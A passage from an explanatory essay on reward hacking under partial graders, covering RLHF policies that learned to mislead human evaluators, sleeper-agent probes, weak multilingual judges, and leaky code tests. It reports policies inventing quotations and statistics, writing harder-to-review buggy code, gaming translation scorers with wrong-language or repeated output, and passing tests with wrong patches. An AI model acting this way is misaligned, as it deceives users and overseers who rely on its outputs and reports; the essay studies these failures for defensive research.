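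Each FPR is based on about 100 questions. If every output received one verdict, the increases of 18 to 24 points have a margin of error of about 13 points, so their direction is much more certain than their size. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two QuALITY settings and for 90% in the programming one, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. With only ten programmers, however, the programming comparison barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

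As a control, the researchers trained policies on the gold labels. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose far less than with the imperfect rewards. On QuALITY, this reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the arguments stayed weak and often left evaluators unsure. On the programming task, the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked.

### Better arguments and less readable programs

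The QuALITY policy made up evidence both before and after RLHF. The evidence it made up before RLHF was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators noticed. In one case after RLHF, the policy supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with what looked like quotations from the passage, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. The evaluator accepted the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

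The trained policy also contradicted itself less. Before RLHF, it sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards it kept to one side, which removed a sign that evaluators had used to catch wrong answers. Its faulty reasoning about causes also became harder to spot.

Incorrect programs changed in a similar way. Evaluators often looked first for common slips, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained policy made fewer of them. It also wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. One problem asked whether segments of a list could add up to zero. Before RLHF, the policy wrote a program with its mistake in a short, clearly named function, where the evaluator found it. After RLHF, its program had nested loops and no helper functions, so the evaluator relied on tests. The program passed all of those tests but only 26.8%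 of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program the evaluator had rejected.

Another problem was about winter tyres that wear out after a fixed number of days. The trained policy's program counted the freezing days and divided by the tyres' lifespan, ignoring the order in which the days fell. It passed three tests that an evaluator wrote, but only 44.7% of the full set. The policy had never seen the evaluators' tests, but they were easy, like the ones it had trained on.

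### A probe that worked on planted deception

If people can't see that an output is wrong, perhaps the model's internal activity gives it away. Earlier work at Anthropic had tested this on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. A probe, meaning a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, identified the flawed programs almost perfectly. Its AUROC was 99.3%, where 50% is chance. (AUROC is the same measure as the AUC that Wang used for judges.)

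The probe is built from only two short exchanges. In both, someone asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two exchanges gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations on a new program lie along it.

Wen and colleagues strengthened this method with a small neural network and searched over its settings, but even the best version did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two modes, which gives the probe a difference to find. A policy that has drifted towards code that passes easy tests has no such switch, and may contain no internal sign that a given program is wrong. The result doesn't rule out other kinds of probe, but it shows that success on planted deception is poor evidence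 that a detector will work on errors that training produced by accident.

### What the policy and the reward model could read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from faults in the training code. They had planned to build on the study and began by rerunning the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. At first their results matched the published ones, with the training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained policies each settled on one letter, either A or B, and gave it in about 98% of their answers. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

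They then found two problems in the code. The first was that neither QuALITY reward model received the passage during RL. Each scored only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could not check whether a quotation was real. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on human verdicts without the passages in its input.

The second problem was that the policy saw only the start of each passage, because the code cut passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can't read more than 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but this was far more than necessary. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the short one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o said it didn't in about 86 to 88% of cases.

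A policy that answered the other 13% or so correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 56% of the time. It started at about 52%, so it had very little room to improve its accuracy and could gain much more by arguing well. The control run on gold labels improved correctness, so if it also used the shortened passages, they must have contained some useful information. But the reward models could hardly have trained the policy to use that information, because they couldn't distinguish a faithful reading from an invented one.

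The programming task also had a truncation problem, though a milder one. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would partly explain why evaluators found them hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation accounted for most of the effect there.

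### The corrected run

In their corrected version of the QuALITY experiment, Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also made the policy reason before it answered, whereas the original policy had answered first and then justified its answer. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the passage again.

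| Run | Text available | Accuracy before and after RLHF | Reward up while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | Start of passage for the policy, none for the reward model | About 52%, then about 50% | Yes |
| Corrected, Llama 3.1 | Full passage for both | 49%, then 72% | No |
| Truncation restored, Llama 3.1 | As in the original | Stayed near chance | No |

The corrected run reversed the original result. When the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it, RLHF with a general reward model taught the policy to answer correctly. The policy also stopped favouring one letter.

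The third run is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in the original experiment entirely to the missing text. Yet when they removed the text again, the hacking pattern didn't come back. The missing text explains the difference in accuracy between their two runs, but the pattern must have disappeared for another reason, either the newer model or the new prompts. They didn't test these separately, but argue that the original result is fragile either way.

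The new prompts may have mattered more than they seem to, because invented quotations were among the original policy's main tactics. The prompts told the policy that an external checker would mark each quotation as genuine or not, and told the reward model to distrust any quotation the checker hadn't verified. With these marks, a reward model can understand more of the argument, even without the passage.

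Chandna and colleagues looked for reward that rose while accuracy fell. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only about two points on a task where guessing scores 50%, so there is little difference between falling slightly and staying near chance. If reward rose in the third run while accuracy did not change, that would still be reward hacking in the wider sense. The arguments could also have become more persuasive without anyone knowing, because nobody asked people to judge the new outputs.

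The evidence against the original result is therefore partial too, as Chandna and colleagues acknowledge. They reran one of the three settings and did no human study, partly because each run took eight high-end GPUs about three days. The ICLR 2026 version adds no experiments to the earlier online draft. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. They doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on feedback from paid annotators.

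### Was the missing text a mistake?

Chandna and colleagues raised these problems with the original researchers, who replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They said they had withheld the article from the reward model to imitate a person who doesn't have time to check a long article for every answer. They added that truncation is common in widely used RL software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also stressed that they had never instructed the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

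The last point is fair. The model was rewarded for scoring well with a reward model, and its effect on human evaluators was measured separately. But a realistic time limit is a different constraint from a missing passage. The evaluators in the study had three minutes and the whole text, so they could look up a suspicious quotation, while the reward model didn't have the text and couldn't be used to check quotations against it. Earlier experiments that withheld the text from judges gave them other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer.

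The original paper also describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage, so readers had no reason to suspect it. The missing passage changes what they should conclude. For someone training a model, whether their own grader also lacks the source text matters more than whether the researchers meant to withhold it.

### How much of the finding survives

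The human measurements still stand. People who had the passage accepted the same wrong answers much more often after the policy was trained, and Chandna and colleagues found no fault in how those verdicts were collected. The policy had trained against a reward model that couldn't see the passage, but the arguments it learned also persuaded people who could. Zhou found the same kind of transfer among LLM judges, from the judge used in training to judges that weren't.

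The result now describes a different kind of grader. Suppose the pharmacy showed its assistant only the Tigrinya translation, never the English label, and gave the model only the words "Take 2 tablets". The model would have to invent the interval between doses, and the assistant would have no grounds to object. Labels with a confident, complete instruction would score better than labels with a gap, so training would produce more of them. This would happen even if the assistant were perfectly fluent in Tigrinya.

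This is an extreme case of partial understanding. A grader without the source accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, except where it can guess from general knowledge. The reward therefore depends on other differences between outputs, which in QuALITY meant the quality of the argument.

Even occasional checking favours honesty, as long as the policy has enough of the text to find a real quotation. Suppose a grader would accept 70% of arguments at face value, but looks up one quotation in five and rejects the argument if the quotation is invented. With one quotation per argument, it would accept 70% of honest arguments and 56% of those with an invented quotation. In the original experiment, the grader never checked quotations, and the policy usually didn't have enough of the text to find a real one.

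We can therefore infer little from this result about ordinary RLHF, in which annotators can usually see the material the model is working from and the model can often do the task. The result is more relevant when the grader cannot see the source at all, as when a reward model scores a summary without the document or a reviewer reads an agent's report but not its log. Using a newer model does not prevent the problem if the reward depends only on persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), 100 steps of RL that rewarded Qwen3 models only for shifting a listener's belief raised invented claims from about one per game to more than six.

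The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the policy saw most problems in full and the tests did measure part of what mattered. That result is statistically weak, however, because it comes from ten evaluators and its significance is borderline. The programs are still better evidence than the QuALITY questions about graders who understand part of the work, even though FPR rose more for the questions.

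Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question for QuALITY. Researchers would give the policy the whole passage and train it with a reward model that imitates people who read that passage for three minutes. New evaluators would then judge outputs from before and after training under the same time limit. A second run without the quotation checker would show whether the checker had suppressed the invented evidence. Researchers could also vary the evaluators' ability and have them mark the exact sentence they doubted, because Wen and colleagues used evaluators of similar skill throughout and asked them only to judge answers right or wrong.

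## Grading text in low-resource languages

The reward model in the QuALITY experiment had no passage to check arguments against. A grader of text in a low-resource language usually has both the source and the output, but understands the output poorly. Many developers rely on such graders because native speakers are hard to recruit and an LLM judge will return a score in almost any language. Plenty of evidence shows that these judges are unreliable, but the evidence that policies learn to exploit them comes almost entirely from machine translation.

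### What a weak reader still notices

Someone with a year of Tigrinya classes can check a text's script, length, layout and numerals, and will also recognise brand names and loanwords from Italian or English. They can tell roughly whether the text looks like Tigrinya, but this is less reliable. Amharic, a related Ethiopian language, uses the same script, so a label in Amharic would pass the pharmacy's script check.

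The same reader may not notice whether a sentence is negated or whether its word endings agree. Register and cultural fit are even harder to judge. The wording may not be polite enough for an elderly patient, and "every 8 hours, with food" is poor advice for a patient keeping a religious fast, however well it is translated.

Language models also know these languages less well. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested six families of models on a task where guessing would score 50%. In languages with few or no resources, the largest models scored between 60% and 69%. One of them, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model, scored 66.7% in these languages and 98.6% in the best-resourced ones. Post-trained models, which developers normally use as judges, did worse than base models, especially in lower-resource languages.

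### Agreement with native speakers

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in languages other than English. The results below come from 2024 studies it summarises, by Dinh, Sato, Watts and their colleagues. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Language | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people |
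|---|---|---|
| English and German | Answers to science exam questions | Correlation 0.95 |
| Gujarati, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu | Translations from English | Correlation 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Ten Indian languages | Which of two answers is better | Kappa 0.49 on average, very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi |
| The same ten | One answer at a time | Kappa 0.31 on average, lower in Bengali and Odia |

The rows use different tasks, judges and measures, so they show a general pattern rather than the exact loss in moving from one language to another. Native speakers can agree on the quality of text in a low-resource language, so low agreement doesn't have to mean that quality is a matter of taste. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), three native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, rated 100 texts for grammar, coherence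 and language correctness. Their agreement was between 0.69 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect, which is above the usual threshold for acceptable agreement.

Judges do better at ranking whole models than at scoring single answers. In the study of ten Indian languages, the judge's ranking of models correlated with the human ranking at 0.76. That may be enough for choosing a product, but it is little help in training with GRPO, which compares several answers from one policy to the same prompt.

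A weak judge can be either lenient or harsh. The review cites a study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the two disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. But *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers did in ten African languages. The gap was smallest for coherence and naturalness, and larger for linguistic accuracy and teaching quality.

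Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge the same questions and answers in up to 25 languages. Every answer was correct, so a good judge would have accepted them all. Verdicts on the same item varied between languages. The average kappa was about 0.3, and verdicts were less consistent in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

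Kappa makes the inconsistency look worse than it is, because a few scattered rejections can produce a low value when a judge accepts nearly everything. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions, but its kappa was 0.14. The experiment also measures only false negatives, because it included no wrong answers. False negatives can still distort training, as they did for the policies that stopped naming the capitals of former states.

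Combining a judge's verdicts from several languages does not reliably improve its accuracy. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), voting across languages lowered accuracy by about 10 and 17 points on two datasets and raised it by about one point on the other four.

Researchers can instead check the judge in each language, but they often skip this for low-resource languages, where it matters most. In the review, 23 of the 33 papers compared their judge with people or known answers in at least one language, but some did so only in English. Three of the eight papers with no such check used their judge on low-resource languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and the prompting method for each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes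 that covered ten languages. Each institute had people review the responses and the judge's performance in its own languages.

### Damaging a good answer

Some of this checking is possible without native speakers. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts with a good reference answer, damages a copy and asks the judge to choose between them. The undamaged answer is better by construction. A program damages the copy in one of five ways: it cuts off the ending, shuffles the sentences, changes numbers, removes names, or pads the answer with repeated sentences.

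The judge was a compressed version of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. KC used ten reference answers per language and two levels of damage, which gave 200 verdicts per language.

| Language | Chose the better answer | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded answer | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
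| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines accuracy and consistency, then subtracts penalties for favouring one position or padded answers. For Swahili, the calculation is:

(0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.48) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.08) = 0.55

Here 0.08 is the size of the preference for one position. The padding penalty is zero because it applies only when the judge prefers padding more than half the time. The result is 16 points below Hindi's. KC chose the weights, so the separate columns are more informative than the total.

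Excluding ties, the judge's selection error was 34% in Swahili and 18.5% in English. Its Swahili verdicts often changed when the order of the answers changed, but it had no strong preference for either position, so much of the unreliability looks like noise. Noise mostly slows training. A preference for padding is easier for a policy to exploit, because the policy can pad almost any answer. The judge preferred the padded answer in 10 of 40 Hindi verdicts and 3 of 40 English ones, though with only ten reference answers per language, these differences are uncertain.

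The damage also mostly affects things a weak reader can notice, such as length, numbers and names. KC acknowledges that the method doesn't cover subtler errors, so the Swahili judge may do even worse at catching a wrong verb. The program finds names partly by their capital letters, which the Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have. A fluent speaker can damage text more realistically, as the pharmacists did when they altered one property of a label at a time.

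Reward models need the same kind of testing. *M-RewardBench* (2024) compares them across languages using translated test items. Each item comes in two versions, produced by different translation systems. Having both versions helps separate a reward model's weakness in a language from the effects of a bad translation.

### What a translation model learns from a quality score

Quality-estimation models are built to grade translations in languages without reference translations. Given a source sentence and its translation, such a model predicts how good a person would consider the translation.

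Training on a quality estimator's scores can work. Yoo and Lee (2024), in *QE-EBM*, used such scores to train translation models for several languages. Their English–Mongolian model scored 2.5 BLEU points higher than one trained with ordinary supervision. BLEU measures the overlap of words and phrases with a human translation, which the quality estimator doesn't use, so the gain is some evidence of real improvement.

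In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they trained the multilingual model LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca with GRPO. The quality score came from MetricX, which rates translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). They chose language pairs that the model translated poorly but not hopelessly.

They illustrate the scorer's weaknesses with an English sentence about safety in gymnastics, which the model was supposed to translate into Chinese:

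| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an added clause about athletes not having to worry | −2.05 |
| A Chinese translation, followed by the same translation again | −2.91 |

All four scores are close to the maximum. The repetition works because MetricX can also take a reference translation as input. The second copy took the place of the reference, so MetricX in effect compared the translation with itself. A 0.5-billion-parameter model repeated the translation in every output, but the 8-billion-parameter models never did. Liu and colleagues also saw translations that left out essential information.

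In the main experiment, LLaMAX produced the wrong language in 7.7% of its translations before training and 92.4% afterwards. Training amplified an existing flaw with high exposure, meaning that the policy produced it fairly often and the grader accepted it.

Liu and colleagues then added two checks to the reward. A language-identification program gives any output in the wrong language the minimum score of −25. For the rest, a word-alignment program matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision is the share of the translation's words that have a match, and recall is the share of the source's words that do. Added material lowers precision and omissions lower recall. The two combine into a score between 0 and 1:

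alignment = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

reward = MetricX score + 20 × alignment

Copying source words would produce perfect matches, so another program masks passages in a different language before the alignment is scored.

The next table shows results with and without these checks. spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU, and xCOMET is a learned metric that here also uses a reference translation. Both columns average over translations from a set of major languages, and outputs in the wrong language get the minimum xCOMET score. The human reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

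| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| Quality score only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Quality score and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With the quality score alone, the short outputs don't prove that the model omitted content, because most were in the wrong language and languages differ in how many tokens they need to say the same thing.

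In the third row, after the language check had fixed the obvious problem, training raised the xCOMET score but lowered spBLEU. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to over-translation, meaning added content. A developer who relied on xCOMET would have concluded that training had improved the translations and stopped there. Learned metrics can share weaknesses, as the LLM judges did when they all accepted more of the same policy's wrong answers, so it helps to include a different kind of measure.

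Raising the weight on word alignment from 0 to 20 improved spBLEU on validation data from 12.9 to 19.7, but raising it further to 25 lowered the score to 16.7.

Human evaluators confirmed that the full reward improved translation. They preferred the trained model's Azerbaijani-to-Portuguese translation in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. For English to Kannada, a language of southern India, the figures were 51% and 10%. The rest were ties.

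### The same problem between Chinese and English

A grader can fail in well-resourced languages too. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. Their reward model, built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, had learned to score GPT-4o's translations above those of the smaller model they wanted to improve. It ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly.

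During GRPO, the smaller model began adding content that was not in the subtitles, and the reward model scored it highly. The reward kept rising and translation length looked normal. But when GPT-4o scored the outputs, the gap between the policy's translations and the strong ones first narrowed and then widened. Li and colleagues explain that the reward model had been trained only on the starting model's translations, so it couldn't judge the new ones that training produced.

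To fix this, they alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model on the policy's latest translations. GPT-4o's average score for the policy was 3.26 after the first round, 3.68 after the second and 3.53 after the third. Retraining helped, but GPT-4o's average score fell in the last round even though COMETKiwi, a quality-estimation score, still rose slightly.

On a standard benchmark for translating English into Chinese, the first round of this method raised BLEU from 31.5 to 33.3, but the next two lowered it to 30.1. COMETKiwi rose in every round, from 65.4 to 71.9. When the reward model also learned to predict BLEU, both measures kept improving, BLEU to 39.4 and COMETKiwi to 72.6. As in *Mending the Holes*, a signal tied to the actual words helped steady training.

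GPT-4o both supplied the strong subtitle translations and scored the results, so its scores are not an independent test of quality. The remedy also requires a much stronger translator. For Tigrinya, the pharmacy might need to pay people for those translations.

### A label that passes and means something else

Suppose the pharmacy's model translates "Take 2 tablets every 8 hours, with food" into fluent Tigrinya that means "Take 8 tablets every 2 hours, with food." The translation uses the right script and contains both numerals, and a language-identification program would correctly classify it as Tigrinya.

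Word alignment also misses the error. The English label counts as eight words, and we assume for simplicity that each has one counterpart in Tigrinya. All eight still match when the numbers are swapped, so the alignment score is 1 and the label earns the full 20 points. A label that left out "with food" would match only six of the eight source words, giving it a recall of 0.75, an alignment score of 0.86, and a bonus of about 17 points. The reward therefore penalises a missing food instruction but not a dangerous dose, unless the quality score catches it.

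Back-translation can catch the swap. A separate system translates the label into English without seeing the original, and the pharmacy compares the two English versions. Anyone at the counter can see that "8 tablets every 2 hours" is wrong. The table shows what each check should catch, based on how it works.

| Mistake | Language identification | Word alignment | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
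| Label in Amharic | Catches it | Misses it | May miss it |
| Food instruction missing | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Reassuring sentence added | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Numbers swapped | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| "Chew" instead of "swallow" | Misses it | May miss it | May miss it |
| Impolite wording | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |

Back-translation is unreliable for checking the verb because translation systems tend to produce common phrases. "Chew 2 tablets" might come back as "Take 2 tablets" because that is the wording on most labels. Clumsy Tigrinya can also come back as smooth English, so only a fluent reader can reliably catch mistakes in grammar or register.

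If the pharmacy used back-translation as a training reward, the policy could also exploit that by leaving words in English, which back-translation would leave unchanged. The pharmacy would need to keep the language check in the reward, or use back-translation only to audit samples.

### The missing evidence on open-ended chat

An advice chatbot has no source sentence to align with its answer, and back-translation shows what the answer says but not whether the advice is good. The studies of judge reliability suggest that a policy might find weaknesses in how such answers are graded. For example, according to the review, the developers of one benchmark noticed that judges preferred English answers even when users had asked for another language. This resembles the flaw that the translation model learned to exploit, but it doesn't show that a chat model would do the same.

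The closest training experiment is reassuring, at least about fluency. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a Norwegian chat model with LLM judges that often wrote poor Norwegian. Norwegian has about five million speakers and little human-written data for this kind of training. Five native speakers compared responses to 100 prompts and found the trained model more fluent than its own judge 92% of the time.

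Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges. On an automatic fluency scale, the judges scored from 39 to 84, but every policy ended between 92 and 94. The correlation between a judge's fluency and that of the policy trained with it was only 0.067. They suggest that the policies stayed fluent because each trained only on its own outputs, which were fluent from the start.

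These judges wrote Norwegian poorly but read it competently, answering 86% to 92% of questions correctly on a reading test. They also saw a good English answer to each prompt while grading. The pharmacy's assistant, by contrast, doesn't understand the Tigrinya. The experiment also measured how natural the policy's Norwegian was, but a policy that exploits a weak reader might write natural sentences that are wrong.

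No published experiment appears to have trained a chat model against a judge that reads the language poorly and then asked native speakers whether wrong answers had become more convincing. The existing evidence points in both directions. Policies make more mistakes in languages they know less well, so a lenient judge has more errors to reward. But if the judge's verdicts are mostly noise, as some of the Swahili ones seem to be, the policy may learn very little from them.

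## Grading code

Code is easier to check than a Tigrinya label in one respect, because a grader can run it. A test suite gives the same result every time, but it doesn't cover inputs its writer left out. In two minutes, a human reviewer can look over the names, comments, layout and author's summary and notice if something looks odd, but can rarely trace what the code does on an unusual input.

### A function that passes its tests

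Suppose the pharmacy asks a model for a function that works out how many packs of tablets to hand over. The model writes:

```python
def packs_needed(tablets, pack_size):
    """Return the number of packs to dispense, rounding up."""
    return tablets // pack_size + 1
```

The `//` sign divides and drops the remainder, so 42 // 28 is 1, and adding 1 gives two packs. The pharmacy has tests for the first three rows below.

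| Tablets | Pack size | Right answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| 28 (not tested) | 28 | 1 | 2 |

The function returns one pack too many when the number of tablets is an exact multiple of the pack size, which may be the most common case in the shop. The tests miss this bug because their author chose only amounts that need rounding, which seemed like the hard part.

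The model's summary reads "Rounds up so that no patient runs short. All tests pass." The reviewer sees a tidy function with a clear comment and approves it. The reviewer would have rejected a function that only stored the three expected answers, though it would also have passed the tests. The tests and the reviewer together therefore catch more than either does alone, but neither catches the extra pack.

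### Training on tests with gaps

Test suites that developers use for training have gaps of this kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured what happens when a model trains on such a suite. The problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A companion project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

Zhang trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of these problems, using GRPO for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used the extra tests. Both groups used the same problems, settings and random seeds. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance and used the extra tests to score every model on 292 other problems.

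The models that trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training. But the two groups hardly differed on the new problems, where the models that trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat any loss reliably below 1.5 points as acceptable.

Zhang also predicted which problems would produce undeserved rewards. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem. A problem's *leakiness* was the share that failed the extra tests among the programs that passed the original ones. Leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On the 77 problems Zhang had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Like exposure, leakiness depends on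 both the errors a model already makes and the errors its grader accepts. About half of the false positives came from 18 problems, so a developer could start by repairing those.

Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the extra tests have faults too. Some reject correct code, use inputs that the problem rules out, or accept only one convention where the wording allows several. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed 1,342, or 47.57%, as wrong code. The first version of the audit's rules gave 68.84%, and the figure fell as Zhang excluded more faults in the tests. The false positives cluster on certain problems, so the 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. Repeating the experiment with small models from DeepSeek and Meta gave 45.37% and 62.78%, although the audit for the Meta model was the least thorough.

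### Why the wrong programs did not take over

This happens partly because GRPO treats all accepted outputs in a group alike. Suppose the model writes eight versions of the pack function. Three round up correctly, three add one pack too many for exact amounts, and two crash. If the grader rejects only the two that crash, GRPO makes those less likely and reinforces the other six equally, so the reward doesn't move the model from the faulty versions to the correct ones.

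The reward favours wrong code when the only passing programs in a group are false positives. In the Qwen runs, this happened in 11.9% of the groups that had any passing program. A model could have learned from those rewards to exploit gaps in the grading. But false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

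Zhang then checked whether the errors had existed before training. Zhang had the untrained models write new programs for 11 problems that repeatedly produced false positives, and kept only the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 problems, the untrained models produced the typical wrong result at least as often as the trained models did. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on a single exploit. The evidence is consistent with training selecting among existing errors rather than creating new ones.

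This weakens the strong form of the worry that a model trained by a partial grader learns to exploit whatever the grader misses. The grader had real, repeatable errors and rewarded more than a thousand bugs, yet the models improved about as much as they did with far better tests. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded anything containing "python", their models collapsed, probably because that one word earned the reward on every sum, whereas a missing test on one MBPP problem doesn't help a model earn reward on the next. Zhang also cites a theory by Rad and colleagues that wrong outputs die out as long as the grader accepts right ones more often than wrong ones. The MBPP tests easily meet that condition, but the wrong programs in these runs mostly persisted.

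The result supports only limited conclusions. Training added only about two points on the new problems in either group, and the data allow, at 95% confidence, a loss of up to 0.75 points, about a third of that gain. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were short. Zhang's second preregistered experiment, which ran the DeepSeek and Meta models for 800 steps, found no increase in false positives, but the Meta runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points. Even 800 steps may be too few, since the policy that deceived Liu and colleagues' judges took 700 to 1,000 steps to develop its strategy.

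Zhang measured only whether the programs worked. Training could make bugs harder for a reader to find without changing correctness, as Wen and colleagues reported after training on two easy tests per problem.

Larger models may also make subtler mistakes. Zhang asked strong models to tell correct programs from confirmed wrong ones by reading them, without running them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an AUC of about 0.89 on small models' programs and 0.62 on its own, where 0.5 is chance. A different model did about as badly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs, so the errors themselves seem to have been hard to see. The two sets of programs differ in other ways, but a reviewer who catches a small model's bugs may miss more of a stronger model's.

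### Patches that pass by mistake

Most professional programming means changing a large existing project. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified imitates this with 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the project and a description of the problem, then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark runs tests from the project to check whether the patch passes.

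Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 of these problems, then ran the real tests on each patch to see whether any would pass. At least one wrong patch passed on 9 problems at the first attempt, and on 14 after two more rounds in which the model could see why its earlier patches had failed. The model calls cost about six dollars. A smaller check of R2E-Gym, a collection for training coding models, found the same weakness in 4 of 16 usable problems.

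Rajan also looked at the results of 134 models on these problems. After adjusting for difficulty as rated by human programmers, Rajan found that pass rates were 14.14 points higher on the 14 weak problems than on the rest. This suggests that some passes were undeserved, but it doesn't prove it, because all 14 weak problems came from two projects, astropy and Django, which may differ from the others in more than their tests. Adding more models does little to rule this out, since every model attempted the same 49 problems.

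A more direct method is to strengthen the tests and rerun patches that already passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 30 leading coding agents, adding tests that cover code the original tests never reached and tests that target plausible but wrong patches. The new tests rejected about a fifth of the patches, and the leading score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. *RoboBugBench* (2026) and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cite several other estimates, which differ partly because they count different things.

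| What the figure counts | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Problems whose tests accept at least one wrong patch | 14 of 49 | Rajan |
| Problems whose tests accept at least one wrong patch | 77% | Cited in *RoboBugBench* |
| Passing patches that are wrong | 7.8% on average for three systems | Cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* |
| Passing patches that stronger tests reject | 19.78% | Yu and colleagues |
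| Passing patches that behave differently from the human solution | 29.6% | Cited in *RoboBugBench* |

The first two rows describe the tests and depend on how hard someone tries to fool them. The other rows also depend on what the models wrote. The last row probably overstates the errors, because a patch can behave differently from the human solution and still be acceptable.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a project's maintainers usually write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers found new tests tied to details of the human patch in 53 of the 500 problems, and revised or removed them before counting. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a repaired set of problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark. In 75 of the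 102 revised problems, the tests required wording, types or orderings that the description never mentioned. Training on such tests would reward a model for guessing how the original programmer solved the problem.

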